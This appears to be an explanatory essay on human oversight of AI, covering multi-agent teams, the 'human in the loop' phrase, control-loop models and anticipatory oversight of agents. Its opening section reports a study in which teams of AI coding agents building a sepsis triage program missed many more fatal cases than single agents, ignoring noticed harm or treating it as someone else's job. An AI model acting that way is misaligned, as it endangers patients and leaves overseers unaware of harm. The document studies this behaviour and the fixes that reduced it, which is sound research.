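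Information can also get lost within a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

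No program could both stay within the budget and catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients. Treating n patients brings the average cost to 500 + 35n dollars per patient, so the budget covers treatment for 14, at most half of the cases. Catching 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured the choice by the share of cases the finished program caught.

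With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. Better models did not always produce larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

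Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. A coder working on one module often had no reason to run the assembled program on patient data, so the team was less likely to discover the missed cases. Agents in a team that did notice harm were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Another language model classified this behaviour from the agents' transcripts, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

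In the basic team, the coders could not send messages to the manager or to one another. Adding a shared chat narrowed the gap with only some models, and review by other agents mostly did not narrow it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams of all five models returned to the range of a single agent when the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder was made responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any file. This fits the earlier cases of missed feedback, since information helped little until a team member had the duty and authority to act on it.

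All the agents in a team ran the same model, and the study treats the single agent's choice as correct. A hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. Even so, an operator who tests one agent and then deploys nine would get a very different balance from the one tested.

### Does "loop" still describe the work?

Companies that sell AI for decisions such as hiring or medical triage often promise a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase creates a false sense of safety. It mixes two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed without expecting them to act. A control loop, like those in Sheridan's diagrams, has a return path that brings back the effect of each action. Wilson and colleagues say that in a decision system, information arrives from many sources and the decision does not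 routinely return to those sources.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's program reviews 1,000 loan applications and a clerk approves its recommendations. The bank lends to 700 people, and 35 fail to repay. It can measure the 5 per cent default rate among its borrowers, but it never learns how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. Although the clerk takes part in every decision, the bank gets no feedback on wrong refusals that it could use to correct later ones.

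Wilson and colleagues add that the phrase can be convenient for companies. Some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so adding a nominal human reviewer can remove those rights. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

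Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, defend the control loop as a way to describe joint work by people and AI. In their account, people and machines both work as control loops, and each step of a loop can contain smaller loops. A writing assistant may search for material until it has enough, offer the user several tones to choose from, and check a word again when its confidence is low. A designer can use this description to ask where the person should contribute. In emergency care, for example, a program may use health records to predict what treatment a patient will need, while a nurse knows that the patient will also need an interpreter.

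Schrills and Franke present their model as a framework that still needs testing. It is also very general. If all goal-directed work is a loop, calling something a loop doesn't show whether its feedback works. But they too reject the idea of a human in the loop as a fixed checkpoint, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A practical test would be whether the effects of a decision reach someone who can still correct it. A coding agent that runs tests passes, and so does a writer who reads and edits an assistant's sentence. The bank's refusals fail the test, unless it lends to a few of the people it would normally turn down and records what happens.

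In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say that Sheridan's framework was built for physical systems with clear ground truth, where anyone can check the result against facts. Their example of a harder case is an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, answering, declining and forwarding dozens of messages an hour. An instrument can measure an aircraft's altitude, but not whether a refusal was tactful. If the agent handled 40 messages an hour and each took a minute to check, the professor would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking.

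They propose that the professor do most of the supervising before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes down rules, values, and when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the rules. This proposal resembles what Park and colleagues saw among developers, who put much of their effort into plans, reviews and reusable instructions. It also keeps Sheridan's five duties, but puts less weight on monitoring.

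The contrast with physical systems is a little too sharp. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the ground truth existed but they could not see it. Engineers could later install a gauge, but for the professor's messages the nearest equivalent is how people respond. Baum and colleagues want her to inspect logs and justifications that the agent produces, which may leave out the same things as any other report from a trained model. Replies from the recipients would be better evidence, although someone who took offence may not reply.
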